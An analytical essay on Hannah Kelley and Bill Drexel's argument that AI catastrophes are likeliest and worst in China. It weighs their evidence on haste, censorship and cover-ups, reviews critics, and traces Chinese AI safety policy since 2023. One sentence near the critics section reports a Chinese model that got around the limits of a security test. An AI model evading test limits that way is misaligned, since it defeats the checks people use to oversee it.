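# Hannah Kelley on China's approach to AI safety and catastrophic risk

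## Who is Hannah Kelley, and what has she written about China and AI?

Hannah Kelley is a Washington policy researcher. In 2023, she and her colleague Bill Drexel argued that accidents with artificial intelligence (AI) are most dangerous in China. They blamed the Chinese government, which in their view takes risks with technology, hides disasters and handles crises badly.

Hannah Kelley co-wrote *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, a 2023 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. She was then a research assistant, and much of what she has published since is about biotechnology.

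Kelley has a bachelor's degree in international affairs and a master's in international policy from the University of Georgia. CNAS's biographical page *Hannah Kelley* lists three internships during or after her studies. In Atlanta, she worked on export compliance and market research for the US Commerce Department and helped refugee families at the International Rescue Committee. She then joined the Holy See's observer mission to the United Nations, where she covered Security Council business on nuclear nonproliferation, information technology in peacekeeping, and Afghanistan, Haiti and Yemen. An older CNAS biography adds that she wrote reports for the Vatican's offices in Rome and studied the data problems of autonomous weapons, which was her closest recorded work to AI at that stage. Neither biography mentions a technical degree or Chinese studies. The *Foreign Affairs* essay opens with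 the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986, a comparison that may have come from her nonproliferation work or just as easily from Drexel.

Both of them worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a bipartisan, non-profit think tank that Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded in 2007. According to CNAS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it has 45 to 50 full-time staff, had a budget of $13.6 million in fiscal year 2023, and counts among its alumni senior officials at the Pentagon, the State Department, the White House and the CIA. CNAS says its money comes from individuals, companies, foundations and governments, and it publishes the donors' names. It takes no institutional positions, so its papers represent only the views of the people who signed them. Those views do vary. In March 2023 CNAS posted *U.S. and China Can Show World Leadership by Safeguarding Military AI* (2023), a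 call for Washington and Beijing to work out confidence-building measures together. Three months later it was promoting an essay whose first listed remedy was tighter limits on the flow of AI research to China.

Kelley was a research assistant when Foreign Affairs published the essay on 30 May 2023, and a research associate by early August. At CNAS she also helped to launch and run a task force on biotechnology, which seems to have shaped her later career. The centre now describes her as a former research associate, and its undated author note beside her last big report there lists her as a policy advisor at the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB). If she still holds that post, it should end soon, because the Commission's legal authority expires on 31 December 2026, according to its September newsletter (NSCEB, 2026).

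Congress created the Commission in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022 to advise it on what biotechnology means for national security. NSCEB's *About the Commissioners* lists eleven members, four of them sitting legislators and the rest from industry, universities and past governments. The Commission issued its main report in April 2025 under its own name. The recommendations are the commissioners' and are not evidence of Kelley's own views.

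### Accidents, catastrophes and the debate of 2023

An AI accident is serious harm from an AI system that nobody intended. Drexel and Kelley give the small example of the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes before they recovered. Deliberately using a model to design a poison is misuse rather than an accident, however bad the result.

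Accidents and misuse are harder to separate in practice. In an interview that summer, Drexel sorted the dangers of AI into three groups: new capabilities, such as help with bioweapons; technical failures, such as a weapon that mistakes a school for a bunker; and over-reliance on AI built into finance or defence. The first mostly leads to misuse, and the other two lead to accidents. The essay's list of near-term warnings includes both kinds of danger. One item is a 2022 experiment in which drug researchers had an AI system propose 40,000 potential biochemical weapons in under six hours. Because they did this deliberately, the experiment is evidence about misuse, and it bears on accidents only if one also explains how such a system could escape its makers' control.

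Catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that causes large losses of life or wealth and at first exceeds a state's ability to manage it. Chernobyl and the COVID-19 pandemic both qualify. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and neither disaster came close to that. Writers on AI often conflate the two. For example, a commentary that CNAS (2022) posted a year before the essay referred to "existential threats posed by AI accidents" and then cited a log of some 1,200 incidents, from car crashes to racially biased hiring decisions. Drexel and Kelley were more careful. They explicitly set aside the most extreme fears and argued about large calamities in the near term, so even a reader who thinks human extinction by AI is absurd still has to answer their argument.

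They were writing during a loud public argument about AI. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and Microsoft and Google hurried out rivals. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, left Google and urged scientists not to scale the technology up until they knew whether they could control it. In May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". Wright (2023), in *The AI revolution calls for a foreign policy revolution*, set this remark beside Altman's earlier and blunter "lights out for all of us". On 30 May, the day the *Foreign Affairs* essay appeared, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that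 ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Prominent figures from China's AI community signed it, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) later noted. Others thought the fears were exaggerated. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, held that the risks of AI are often "more evolutionary than revolutionary". China figured in the American argument mainly as a rival. Wright warned that a cold war between the two AI powers was a recipe for apocalypse, and a July report by Matt Sheehan for the Carnegie Endowment (2023) complained that foreign commentators either dismissed China's AI rules as irrelevant or used them as a political prop.

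### The writings on AI

While most participants in this debate asked how dangerous the technology was, Drexel and Kelley asked where an accident was most likely to become a disaster. They based their answer on China's political system and its history of industrial and medical accidents.

The essay carries both names and doesn't show who wrote what, but a joint interview with the China-Russia Report, a newsletter edited by Joe Webster of the Atlantic Council, shows who said what. CNAS lists it as *Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley on Chinese AI* (2023), dated 9 August, and the full exchange is in Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*. When Webster asked why the danger was greatest in China, Kelley answered first. She worried about what produces Chinese optimism about AI, above all a loose safety culture (the habits and incentives that determine how seriously a country treats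 hazards) and a public that never hears about the failures. She did not think the optimism was dangerous in itself. She also doubted that China's support for international standards was sincere, given how it behaves at home.

In the interview, Drexel's remedies were monitoring Chinese laboratories and restricting chips, while Kelley talked about standards. She wanted democratic states to write them even though other states might ignore them, since a written standard at least gives "something concrete to weigh behaviors against". She was also the one who stressed AI's promise in medicine, farming and climate policy, and she said that the stakes were high on both sides. The two didn't contradict each other, and an interview is weak evidence of who contributed what to a joint argument. Still, Kelley returned to the question of who writes the rules in nearly everything she published afterwards.

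*Behind China's Plans to Build AI for the World* (2023), the next article by Drexel and Kelley, is about China's export of AI. POLITICO Magazine published it on 30 November, after an autumn in which Western governments had produced several AI initiatives, including President Biden's executive order and the Bletchley declaration from a British summit on AI safety. While the West negotiated over the rules of the road, Drexel and Kelley argued, China was "building the road itself" by working with allies and client states to set up Chinese-built AI ecosystems abroad. These could pose global risks if they became established and spread. They wanted the United States to offer other countries the education, tools and infrastructure to start their own AI efforts. On the same day, in the POLITICO Tech podcast episode *How China is beating the U.S. at AI* (2023), they said that China was ahead in one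 respect, the export of AI.

In the essay, the danger starts inside China and may spread beyond its borders. The article describes Chinese systems already in use in other countries, where any weakness in how they were made would also be present. But exported AI is a safety problem, rather than a commercial or political one, only if Chinese AI is less safe, and a product's popularity isn't evidence either way.

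The article's forecast about exports has held up well. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded in 140 markets within weeks of its release, and warned that cheaper, "good enough" Chinese products might become the default in much of the developing world. Semafor's *Token diplomacy* reported that Singapore and the Saudi oil company Aramco seem untroubled about using Chinese AI for their localised models. Part of the appeal is that many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone can run or modify them. Meanwhile, Semafor also described Pax Silica, an American effort that has drawn in dozens of countries to reduce their reliance on China.

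The contrast between a China that builds infrastructure and a West that writes the rules now looks dated, because China does both. The Digital Silk Road, the digital arm of China's Belt and Road investment programme, began with cables and telecoms networks. DFRLab's *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road* (2026) describes how it has moved since 2023 towards AI governance, technical standards and training. China has also launched an international body for AI cooperation, WAICO, whose 29 founding members include Indonesia, Brazil, South Africa and Russia. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reported that Beijing plans to enlarge it greatly. These developments make Kelley's interest in who sets the standards look more relevant.

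These three pieces, all from 2023 and all with Drexel, are Kelley's main writings on Chinese AI. *Catalyzing Crisis*, a long CNAS report from 2024 on AI catastrophe and China, repeats much of the essay's argument, but Drexel wrote it with Caleb Withers, not Kelley.

### The biotechnology papers

By then Kelley had turned to biotechnology. She alone wrote *Biotech Matters* (20 February 2024), which introduced a series by members of the CNAS biotechnology task force. In it she complained that AI was drawing Washington's attention away from biotechnology. Vivek Chilukuri, who directs the technology programme at CNAS, and Kelley wrote the full-length report *Biopower* (15 January 2025).

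The biotechnology papers portray China much as the AI essay does. The essay describes the country as on a "feverish sprint" to lead in AI, and *Biotech Matters* describes it as in "an all-out sprint" to overtake the United States in biotechnology, backed by state plans and state money. As in the essay, Kelley fears misuse, here including new bioweapons, unethical genetic experiments and mass surveillance, and believes that democracies must set the norms. She warned that if the United States fell behind, it would cede to China the power to "set and enforce rules of the road", the same image she and Drexel had used in POLITICO Magazine three months earlier. Chilukuri and Kelley proposed a global summit on biotechnology safety modelled on the Bletchley meeting, and asked Washington to declare red lines for unacceptable research.

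Both the essay and *Biopower* discuss He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018. In the essay, Drexel and Kelley treat him as typical of a society that sees little risk in new technology, and they stress that he botched the experiment. In *Biopower*, Chilukuri and Kelley use the case to show that China and the United States disagree about the ethics of biological engineering. They acknowledge that China has since tightened its ethics rules for research on people, but object that the new rules exempt private companies.

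The larger difference is that the biotechnology papers are about winning a competition with China. *Biotech Matters* is full of national rankings. The United States held about 59 percent of the value of the world's biotechnology sector in 2021 against China's 11 percent, but China produced a third of the most influential papers in synthetic biology, the design of new biological systems. Chilukuri and Kelley asked for at least $20 billion in new federal money. Four of their five arguments for American leadership concern what the country would gain or avoid losing: protection from pandemics, military applications, economic growth, and cleaner and more secure energy. Only the fifth is about norms, and there they mostly criticize deliberate conduct. They write that the Chinese government has shown few qualms about using biotechnology for population control and to repress minorities such as the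 Uyghurs. None of the five arguments involves officials hiding a small accident until it becomes a large one, which is the mechanism at the centre of the AI essay.

This is slightly at odds with the earlier work. In 2023 Drexel and Kelley treated haste as a cause of disaster and blamed Beijing for it. In 2025 Kelley and her new co-author told Washington that gradual progress would guarantee falling behind, though they also asked for responsible development. The two positions are consistent if a country with a free press and working courts can safely move faster than one without, but that claim about American safeguards needs its own evidence.

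## Why do Kelley and Drexel expect the worst AI accidents in China?

Drexel and Kelley argue that the Chinese government's haste and relaxed attitude to risk would make AI accidents more frequent, and that its cover-ups would make each accident worse. *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* treats these two claims as one, though the evidence about cover-ups is much better.

### The Chernobyl comparison

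The worst nuclear catastrophe of the Cold War was the accident at the Chernobyl power station in Ukraine, although most people who feared a catastrophe had feared a nuclear war. Operators made a series of mistakes with a badly designed reactor, and the Soviet authorities then bungled the response. Drexel and Kelley write that the accident released 400 times the radiation of the Hiroshima bomb, and that estimates of the premature deaths range from hundreds to tens of thousands. They think an engineer's error could similarly cause an AI catastrophe while governments are focused on the arms race.

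The comparison needs an explanation of how an AI error could kill people or ruin an economy. Drexel and Kelley point to AI-designed poisons and market failures like the 2010 flash crash, and they raise the possibility of an AI-powered cyberattack running out of control. Their precedent for the cyberattack is NotPetya, malicious software that Russia launched against Ukraine in 2017 and that then infected computers around the world.

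These are fair examples of software that did harm quickly, or could have. But none of them happened in China, and both NotPetya and the poison experiment began with a deliberate act. The case for China in particular needs other support.

### Optimism about AI

Drexel and Kelley start with Chinese attitudes toward AI. They quote Kai-Fu Lee, a veteran technology executive in China, on AI risks that would "scare away risk-sensitive American politicians" but not Chinese ones. Their main evidence is a poll, Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which covered 19,504 adults in 28 countries. In China, 78 percent agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, the highest share of any country surveyed. In the United States, 35 percent agreed, and only the Netherlands, Canada and France had lower shares.

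The question was about products and services, so many respondents were probably thinking of shopping and translation apps rather than laboratory accidents. The gap was narrower when Ipsos asked whether such products made people nervous. Thirty percent of Chinese respondents said yes, compared with 52 percent of Americans and 20 percent of Japanese respondents.

The Chinese sample is also unrepresentative. Ipsos warns that its online respondents in mainland China tend to be more urban, educated or affluent than the population, and such people view AI more favorably. Across all 28 countries, 59 percent of the most educated respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 45 percent of the least educated. A representative sample might lower the Chinese figure by several points but would be unlikely to close the 43-point gap.

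The cause of the optimism is less clear. Drexel and Kelley attribute it to censorship, because people who never hear about technological disasters see little to fear. The same poll gives some reason to doubt this. Indians (71 percent) and Peruvians (70 percent) were nearly as hopeful as the Chinese, though neither country has anything like Chinese censorship. Russians, whose state controls much of the news, were at 53 percent, one point above the average. Ipsos instead pointed to economic development in the title of its summary, *Opinions about AI vary depending on countries’ level of economic development*. People in fast-growing economies may have seen technology make their lives better. An essay in Asterisk magazine suggests that what outsiders call enthusiasm is the one response to disruption that Chinese society has learned to regard as permissible. If so, some of the 78 percent may have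 said they were hopeful because that seemed the safe answer.

Kelley's own account is more careful than the essay's because she located the danger in the causes of the optimism. Besides the loose safety culture and the public kept in the dark, she cited a drive to go where Americans won't and a long history of mishandled crises in the interview with Joe Webster. Drexel then passed on a saying that China is still in its *Star Trek* phase while America is in its *Black Mirror* phase, after the television series about technology gone wrong. Kelley added that America had been in the *Star Trek* phase too, until hard lessons moved it on. She did not expect China to follow any time soon, since the Chinese media report no such lessons.

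So far it hasn't. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the Chinese share that sees more benefits than drawbacks rose by nine points between 2022 and Ipsos's 2025 wave, which would put it at about 87 percent. This fits Kelley's forecast, though it is weak support for her explanation, because the share rose by ten points in France and twelve in Germany, where the press is free to report every failure. (Both started from much lower levels.)

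If Kelley is right that optimism is only a symptom, the poll matters less than the essay suggests, and the important question is whether China learns from its accidents.

### Disaster amnesia

Drexel and Kelley use the term "disaster amnesia" for a public's failure to remember and learn from disasters because the state suppresses news of them. In their account, officials generally keep an accident out of the news or understate the death toll. The public does not get angry, or does not stay angry, so nobody forces the government to change the rules. Businesses that cut corners face no consequences and continue to do so. In the United States, by contrast, they expect a disaster to lead to new rules. Their example is the February 2023 derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, after which state legislators were soon working on rail safety.

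The most extreme Chinese case in the essay is a series of at least 40 nuclear tests between 1964 and 1996, which the government has never acknowledged as a disaster. Drexel and Kelley write that radiation from the tests led to nearly 200,000 premature deaths. They name no source for this number, so it should count as their claim rather than an established toll.

They also discuss three scandals that did become public: toxic toothpaste in 2007, poisoned infant formula in 2008 and the collision of two high-speed trains near Wenzhou in 2011. Each time, they say, the government found scapegoats and announced reforms that had little effect on safety. At Wenzhou the authorities buried the wreckage. These cases don't fit well with a theory about suppressed news, since the public knew about all three and was furious. Drexel and Kelley reply that the outcry never lasted, and that the media have become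 far more restricted under Xi Jinping, so a similar scandal might not become public today. They may be right about the media, but they offer no measure of safety before and after the scandals, so it is hard to know how much the reforms achieved.

Better evidence for the part about accountability comes from economics. In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, Fisman and Wang (2015) compared Chinese firms with and without political connections and found that workers at the connected firms died at two to three times the rate of workers at the others. This is what one would expect if powerful friends protect careless employers. A chapter in a Carnegie Endowment study of the Communist Party describes a related mechanism, in which the Party's need to justify its history makes it less able to learn from past mistakes.

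Chinese aviation is evidence against this. A series of fatal crashes between 1990 and 2002 gave Chinese airlines a reputation as some of the most dangerous in the world. According to New York University's Marron Institute, China then overhauled the sector in less than a decade, largely by copying good rules from abroad, while Boeing, Airbus and the American aviation regulator all pressed for reform. Flight Safety Foundation's *Civil Aviation Administration of China Recognized for Safety Efforts* (2009) announced an award to the Chinese regulator for keeping flying safe while traffic grew at twice the world average. Liu Zhen reported in the South China Morning Post that by February 2022 Chinese passenger airlines had flown 100 million hours over 137 months without a major accident, a world record. The safety record is still strong despite the crash a month later of a China Eastern jet in Guangxi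 with 132 people on board.

The state also let the press discuss the earlier failures. The Los Angeles Times' *China’s Aviation Agency Assailed on Safety* reported that, after the crashes of 1992, the official China Daily accused airlines of sacrificing maintenance and professional standards to expand, and another paper listed the industry's "six big problems". The press was freer then, so this is poor evidence about Xi's China, but it shows that the Party can tolerate bad news about a technology when it wants that technology fixed.

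Aviation may be a special case, though, because foreign manufacturers and regulators had a stake in Chinese safety and could check on it, and a crashed airliner is hard to hide. Drexel and Kelley's account fits better where outsiders can't look. The Chinese military, for example, has also had fatal air crashes, and Setopati, a Nepali news site, noted in its report on the 2022 disaster that few details of them are available. Disclosure is patchy in other countries too. In *Publication of air crash probes falls short, safety advocates say* (Lampert, 2026), an executive at the airlines' trade group IATA said that final reports appear for only about half of the accidents that countries investigate under international rules.

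Official figures show that workplace deaths in general have fallen too. *Workplace accidents and deaths decline in 2025* (Jiang, 2026) reports more than 19,800 accidents and 18,000 deaths that year, down 8.7 and 7 percent from 2024. *China workplace deaths drop sharply in 2024* (Jiang, 2025) reports that deaths in 2024 were 28 percent lower than in 2020, according to officials. Both reports come from China Daily, a state newspaper, and repeat a ministry's figures.

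China Labour Bulletin, a workers' rights group from Hong Kong, is more critical of the official figures. Its *Work safety* puts the fall between 2005 and 2019 at 96 percent for coal mining and about 77 percent for all work. It adds that part of the overall fall is an artefact, because from 2015 the government stopped counting what it calls "non-production accidents", and that the exact method remains opaque. Official counts also frequently leave out subcontracted workers, and small mines often conceal accidents. Even so, China Labour Bulletin accepts that workplaces have become safer, while warning that the hazards are moving into services and e-commerce. The fall is probably real, although the exact figures are probably wrong.

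Fisman and Wang's study helps explain both points. The excess in deaths at connected firms was smaller in provinces where safety regulators had to meet safety targets to win promotion. Officials evidently respond when Beijing ties their careers to safety, even without public anger. But targets for deaths also create an incentive to underreport them.

Disaster amnesia is too strong as a general rule about China. The country has learned from accidents when its leaders wanted to and when outsiders could help and check. Whether it will learn from AI accidents is an open question, because its leaders also want to develop AI quickly.

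### The sprint to 2030

Beijing has said it wants China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Drexel and Kelley think the rush is itself dangerous. They cite government spending of tens of billions of dollars a year and figures that suggest it was working: China produced about 45 percent more top AI engineers than the United States, and in 2021 its papers drew nearly 30 percent of citations in AI journals, twice the American share.

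Theorists have long worried that competition over AI would make everyone careless. Drexel and Kelley add that a challenger usually takes more risks than the leader because it has to catch up. This is plausible, since a competitor that is behind has less to lose by gambling, but they cite no study of past technology races. The claim also fits a little awkwardly with their own figures, which show China already ahead in engineers and research papers. And a leader with a small margin may feel just as much pressure to hurry.

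Instead of such a study, the essay gives examples of Chinese haste. The largest is the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to collectivise farms and force up steel production, which led to the worst famine in history. Drexel and Kelley put the death toll at 30 million between 1959 and 1961, a common estimate, though historians' figures differ by tens of millions. They also blame haste for the one-child policy of 1979, which left China with some 33 million more males than females, and for a 1996 satellite launch in which the rocket crashed into a Chinese town and killed an unknown number of people. They also cite Wall Street Journal reporting on crumbling dams and schools that China has built abroad.

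Only some of these examples apply to AI. The one-child policy was a deliberate attempt to slow population growth, and its harms came from officials enforcing it. We can learn a lot from the famine about a dictatorship that nobody could correct, but rather little about engineers working with unfamiliar technology. The rocket accident is the closest match, because it was a technical failure in an industry rushing to win customers, and outsiders still do not know how many people died.

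Drexel and Kelley emphasise that He Jiankui, who made the first gene-edited babies, expected praise and at first received it, and that the government turned against him only after an international outcry. But he had worked in secret, and he went to prison. His case is evidence of an ambitious scientist and weak oversight beforehand, but it is doubtful evidence that a whole society sees no risk in technology.

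### When officials hide bad news

The essay is strongest on what happens after something goes wrong. Local officials in an authoritarian system risk their jobs if they report a problem and may get away with hiding it. Their superiors therefore learn of the danger late, when it is harder to contain. Drexel and Kelley explain the famine of 1959 to 1961 the same way. They argue that collectivisation set up the crisis, but that covering up the early signs turned a bad harvest into mass starvation.

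Their modern cases are medical. In the 1990s, they write, at least one million people in China contracted HIV by selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions, while local officials, many of whom were later promoted, suppressed the evidence for years. They again give no source for the figure. When SARS, a lethal respiratory disease, appeared in 2002, the government covered it up for about four months. The outbreak infected more than 8,000 people worldwide and killed 774.

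COVID-19 is the most telling case because China had tried to fix the problem. After SARS, it spent $850 million, by Drexel and Kelley's figure, on public health systems meant to prevent another cover-up. Yet the government did not acknowledge that the virus spread between people until 20 January 2020, weeks after the first recorded case in Wuhan in December 2019. Drexel and Kelley say seven million people had left the city by then. They also accuse the government of lying to the World Health Organization, and suggest that the virus may have escaped in a high-tech accident. Its origin remains in dispute, but the argument about cover-ups holds even if it came from an animal.

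In the interview, Kelley extended the point to people who raise the alarm. The authorities harassed and discredited those who warned about contaminated blood, SARS and COVID-19, and someone thinking of speaking up can see that "the backlash will be great and the impact will be small". This applies quite directly to an AI laboratory, where an engineer may be the only person who knows that a system has misbehaved.

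Concealment matters more when an accident unfolds slowly. In an epidemic or a famine, officials have weeks in which honest reporting would save lives. The flash crash was over within minutes, before any official could have hidden it. China's record on SARS and COVID-19 is therefore highly relevant if AI accidents resemble the release of a new pathogen, but if they resemble a market crash, limiting the damage depends mostly on automatic cut-offs, backups and testing beforehand. Drexel and Kelley list both kinds of hazard without saying that their argument fits the slower kind much better.

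### More accidents, or worse ones?

Even where the mechanism fits, the cases can't show that autocracies do worse in general, because Drexel and Kelley chose them for having gone badly. They don't discuss Bhopal, where gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in democratic India in 1984, or the nuclear meltdowns at Fukushima in democratic Japan in 2011. Nor do they compare accident rates between democracies and autocracies. A proper test would compare how long the authorities took to warn people, and how many died, in every serious accident of a given type in countries of similar wealth. Wealth matters because poor countries have more dangerous factories and weaker hospitals under any government, and China was far poorer during the famine and the blood scandal than it is now.

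Drexel and Kelley concede that disasters could strike anywhere, and that the United States "confronts a high risk of costly failures" because it pioneers new capabilities. This is consistent with expecting the worst accidents in China. A country's total harm from accidents is the number of accidents multiplied by their average harm, and the country with more accidents need not have the worse ones. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this.

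| Invented example | Serious AI accidents in a decade | Average loss per accident | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| China | 8 | $5 billion | $40 billion |
| United States, with more accidents | 50 | $1 billion | $50 billion |

In the first two rows the United States, as the leader, has two and a half times as many accidents, but each Chinese accident causes five times the loss, so China's total loss is twice as large. In the third row the American total is larger, although China's figures are unchanged. The essay gives reasons to think a Chinese accident would be worse, but almost no basis for estimating how many accidents each country would have. The claim that the worst accidents will happen in China is therefore much better supported than the claim that most of the danger is there.

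Drexel and Kelley expected two objections to their view of how likely a Chinese accident is. The first was that China was already regulating AI. They answered that its rules mostly served political control and competitiveness. The second was that China lagged behind the United States and so lacked the riskiest systems. They replied that developers can steal, copy or clone an advanced model and then alter it, perhaps removing its safety features, and that Chinese firms are very good at adapting other people's inventions. This reply is reasonable, but it also weakens their case for focusing on China. If dangerous models spread that easily, an accident with one could begin almost anywhere, and the politics of the country that copied it would matter mainly for the response.

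### The claim in *Catalyzing Crisis*

*Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), Drexel's CNAS report with Caleb Withers, is mainly a guide to AI catastrophes for national security officials. It covers the three groups of dangers from Drexel's interview and adds a heading for the conditions under which people develop AI. The report discusses China mainly under this heading, along with weak safety cultures and competitive pressure.

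Drexel and Withers say that an AI catastrophe is more likely to start in China. This is a stronger claim than the essay's, which was mostly that the danger was more severe there, and which a reader can take to mean worse accidents. They call the "outsized likelihood of AI catastrophes originating from China" perhaps the most underappreciated feature of the subject, and give three reasons: the Party's efforts to speed up AI, its record of mismanaging crises, and its censorship of information on accidents. Since they define a catastrophe partly by a state's initial failure to manage it, bad crisis management raises that likelihood even if China has no more accidents than other countries.

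The longer report, however, uses much the same evidence, including the Ipsos poll, the Great Leap Forward, the satellite launches and the buildings abroad. Drexel and Withers do acknowledge some recent signs of concern for AI safety in China. They also narrow the point about challengers so that it covers only countries that see themselves as slightly behind, which suits China in 2024 better than the broader version did. And they concede that the AI systems of the time did not yet significantly change the risk of catastrophe in any one field, at least not obviously.

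## What do critics say, and what has China done about AI safety since 2023?

Few critics have answered Kelley by name. Most dispute a more general belief, common in Washington, that China does not take AI safety seriously. Both sides have gained new evidence since 2023, including official Chinese warnings that AI could escape human control and a Chinese model that got around the limits of a security test.

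### Critics who cite the work

The most direct criticism comes from Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), two researchers at the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticizes the AI industry. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* cites Drexel and Kelley at least four times as an example of arms-race reasoning. It cites their POLITICO article on China's AI exports, not their *Foreign Affairs* essay on accidents.

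Their argument starts with nuclear power. Before anyone can call a reactor safe, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. Even during an arms race with the Soviet Union, he believed that in a democracy engineers should only estimate the risks, and that the public and its representatives should decide which to accept.

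Governments have not agreed on any such limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have instead set looser standards of their own and justify them by pointing to a race with China. The companies also use terms from safety engineering without the substance behind them. In engineering, a "safety case" is a documented argument that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use, but AI developers apply the term to much vaguer claims, such as that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe. Armed forces that rely on such claims may end up with systems that are unreliable and easy to attack, and the race would then leave America weaker against China.

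This is a serious argument, but Drexel and Kelley are an odd target for it. Khlaaf and Myers West cite them only in groups, alongside sources such as a Financial Times interview with the head of the AI company Anthropic, and never discuss what they wrote. Drexel and Kelley urged American companies and the US government to strengthen their own safety efforts in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*. Their comparison with Chernobyl, where basic safety failed during an arms race, is close to Khlaaf and Myers West's own view. *Biopower* would have been a better target, because in it Kelley and Chilukuri warned that gradual progress meant falling behind.

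The criticism is stronger when it is about how other people use the argument. Someone who believes that China is reckless may conclude that America should be careful, or that it should hurry so that China doesn't reach powerful AI first. In May 2026 President Trump called off the signing of an order on testing powerful AI models, hours before the ceremony, because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. He signed a slimmer version two weeks later (Sheehan 2026, *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*). His decision shows how easily an argument about China can turn into an argument against safety rules at home, though nothing connects it to Drexel and Kelley, and Trump was talking about the lead rather than about accidents.

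In *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant recommended the China sections of the CNAS report *Catalyzing Crisis*. The participant called the report "relatively hawkish" and claimed no expertise, but had moved towards its view after reading it. Drexel and Withers wrote the report, so this is only indirectly a response to Kelley. Another participant, who had spent a decade in China, complained that people often confidently share inaccurate views of the country.

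### Do Chinese experts worry about catastrophe?

In the interview with Joe Webster, Kelley said that relatively few people in China were speaking out about the dangers of AI, and that it was unclear how much influence they had. Drexel mentioned Chinese writings on AI safety collected by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, and thought the writers seemed somewhat peripheral.

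Ding's own view was more mixed. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, from June 2023, he said that about half of some twenty language models he had examined came with a section on ethics, governance or safety, mostly about bias and toxic content. He also cited Zhou Zhihua, who leads a top research team at Nanjing University and had written that researchers should not even touch strong AI. But Ding found the Chinese discussion of long-term dangers less robust and deep than the Western one. He was most annoyed that Americans overestimated Chinese AI. Chinese laboratories had taken one and a half to two years to match GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. This weakens the essay's claim that China's "AI frenzy" was paying off, but leaves its claim about safety largely intact.

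Sheehan (2024) made the stronger challenge a year later in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, pointing to "mounting evidence" that Chinese scientists and officials shared Western fears of extreme risks. One early sign was a 2021 paper co-written by Wen Gao, the director of a major laboratory. Gao and his colleagues considered a system that keeps improving itself until it far surpasses people, and concluded that the result would be catastrophic without sufficient countermeasures. In October 2023, Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, co-wrote a paper with Geoffrey Hinton and others warning of possible human extinction. They asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

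Gao is the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body. Sheehan adds that senior academics have more say over policy in China than in the United States, where company executives tend to dominate the debate. Drexel and Kelley underestimated how senior the worried scientists were, and Gao's paper was already two years old when they wrote.

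Drexel did notice the change. He told Henshall and Gordon (2023), for *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, that Yao's paper was "very interesting" and that its Chinese authors might have cleared it with officials first. If so, the officials may have been worried too, or they may have seen other benefits in safety talks, such as buying time for China to develop its own AI.

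Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, thinks the officials are sincere. In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* (Tse, 2025), he rejected the argument that America need not bother with safety because China doesn't. He noted that Xi Jinping had warned of "unprecedented" risks at a Politburo session that April, and that regulators had recently removed more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market. By Concordia's count, China had issued more national AI standards in half a year than in the previous three years combined.

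Numbers like these measure how active officials are rather than whether anyone is safer, since a product can break Chinese rules without being dangerous and a standard can cover almost any subject. Tse's strongest evidence is that China's national emergency plan now lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. The plan concerns crisis response, where Drexel and Kelley's case is strongest. They would presumably answer that China also prepared for an epidemic after SARS, and that officials still concealed the next one.

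### What are the rules for?

Drexel and Kelley had already argued that China's AI rules mainly served political control and competitiveness. This was about right for the rules of 2023. China's first two AI regulations, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, required "safety evaluations", but Sheehan explains that these were meant to stop content that was politically sensitive or infringed citizens' rights. The generative AI regulation, which took effect in mid-2023, went further in the same direction. Before releasing a model to the public, a company must ask it thousands of questions on subjects from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.

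Sheehan reports that since then the government has also required labels on AI-generated content and acted on psychological harm to users and on job losses. The 2023 reply is therefore out of date on Chinese regulation in general. It is more accurate on catastrophic risk, the essay's subject, because none of these newer rules is about preventing a catastrophe.

The generative AI regulation also suggests that Beijing will not take every risk to catch up with the United States. When it took effect, China's best models were far behind the American ones, and the new tests slowed companies further. Some waited several months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. But Beijing accepted the delay mainly for the sake of censorship, and it is much less clear that it would accept a similar delay to prevent accidents.

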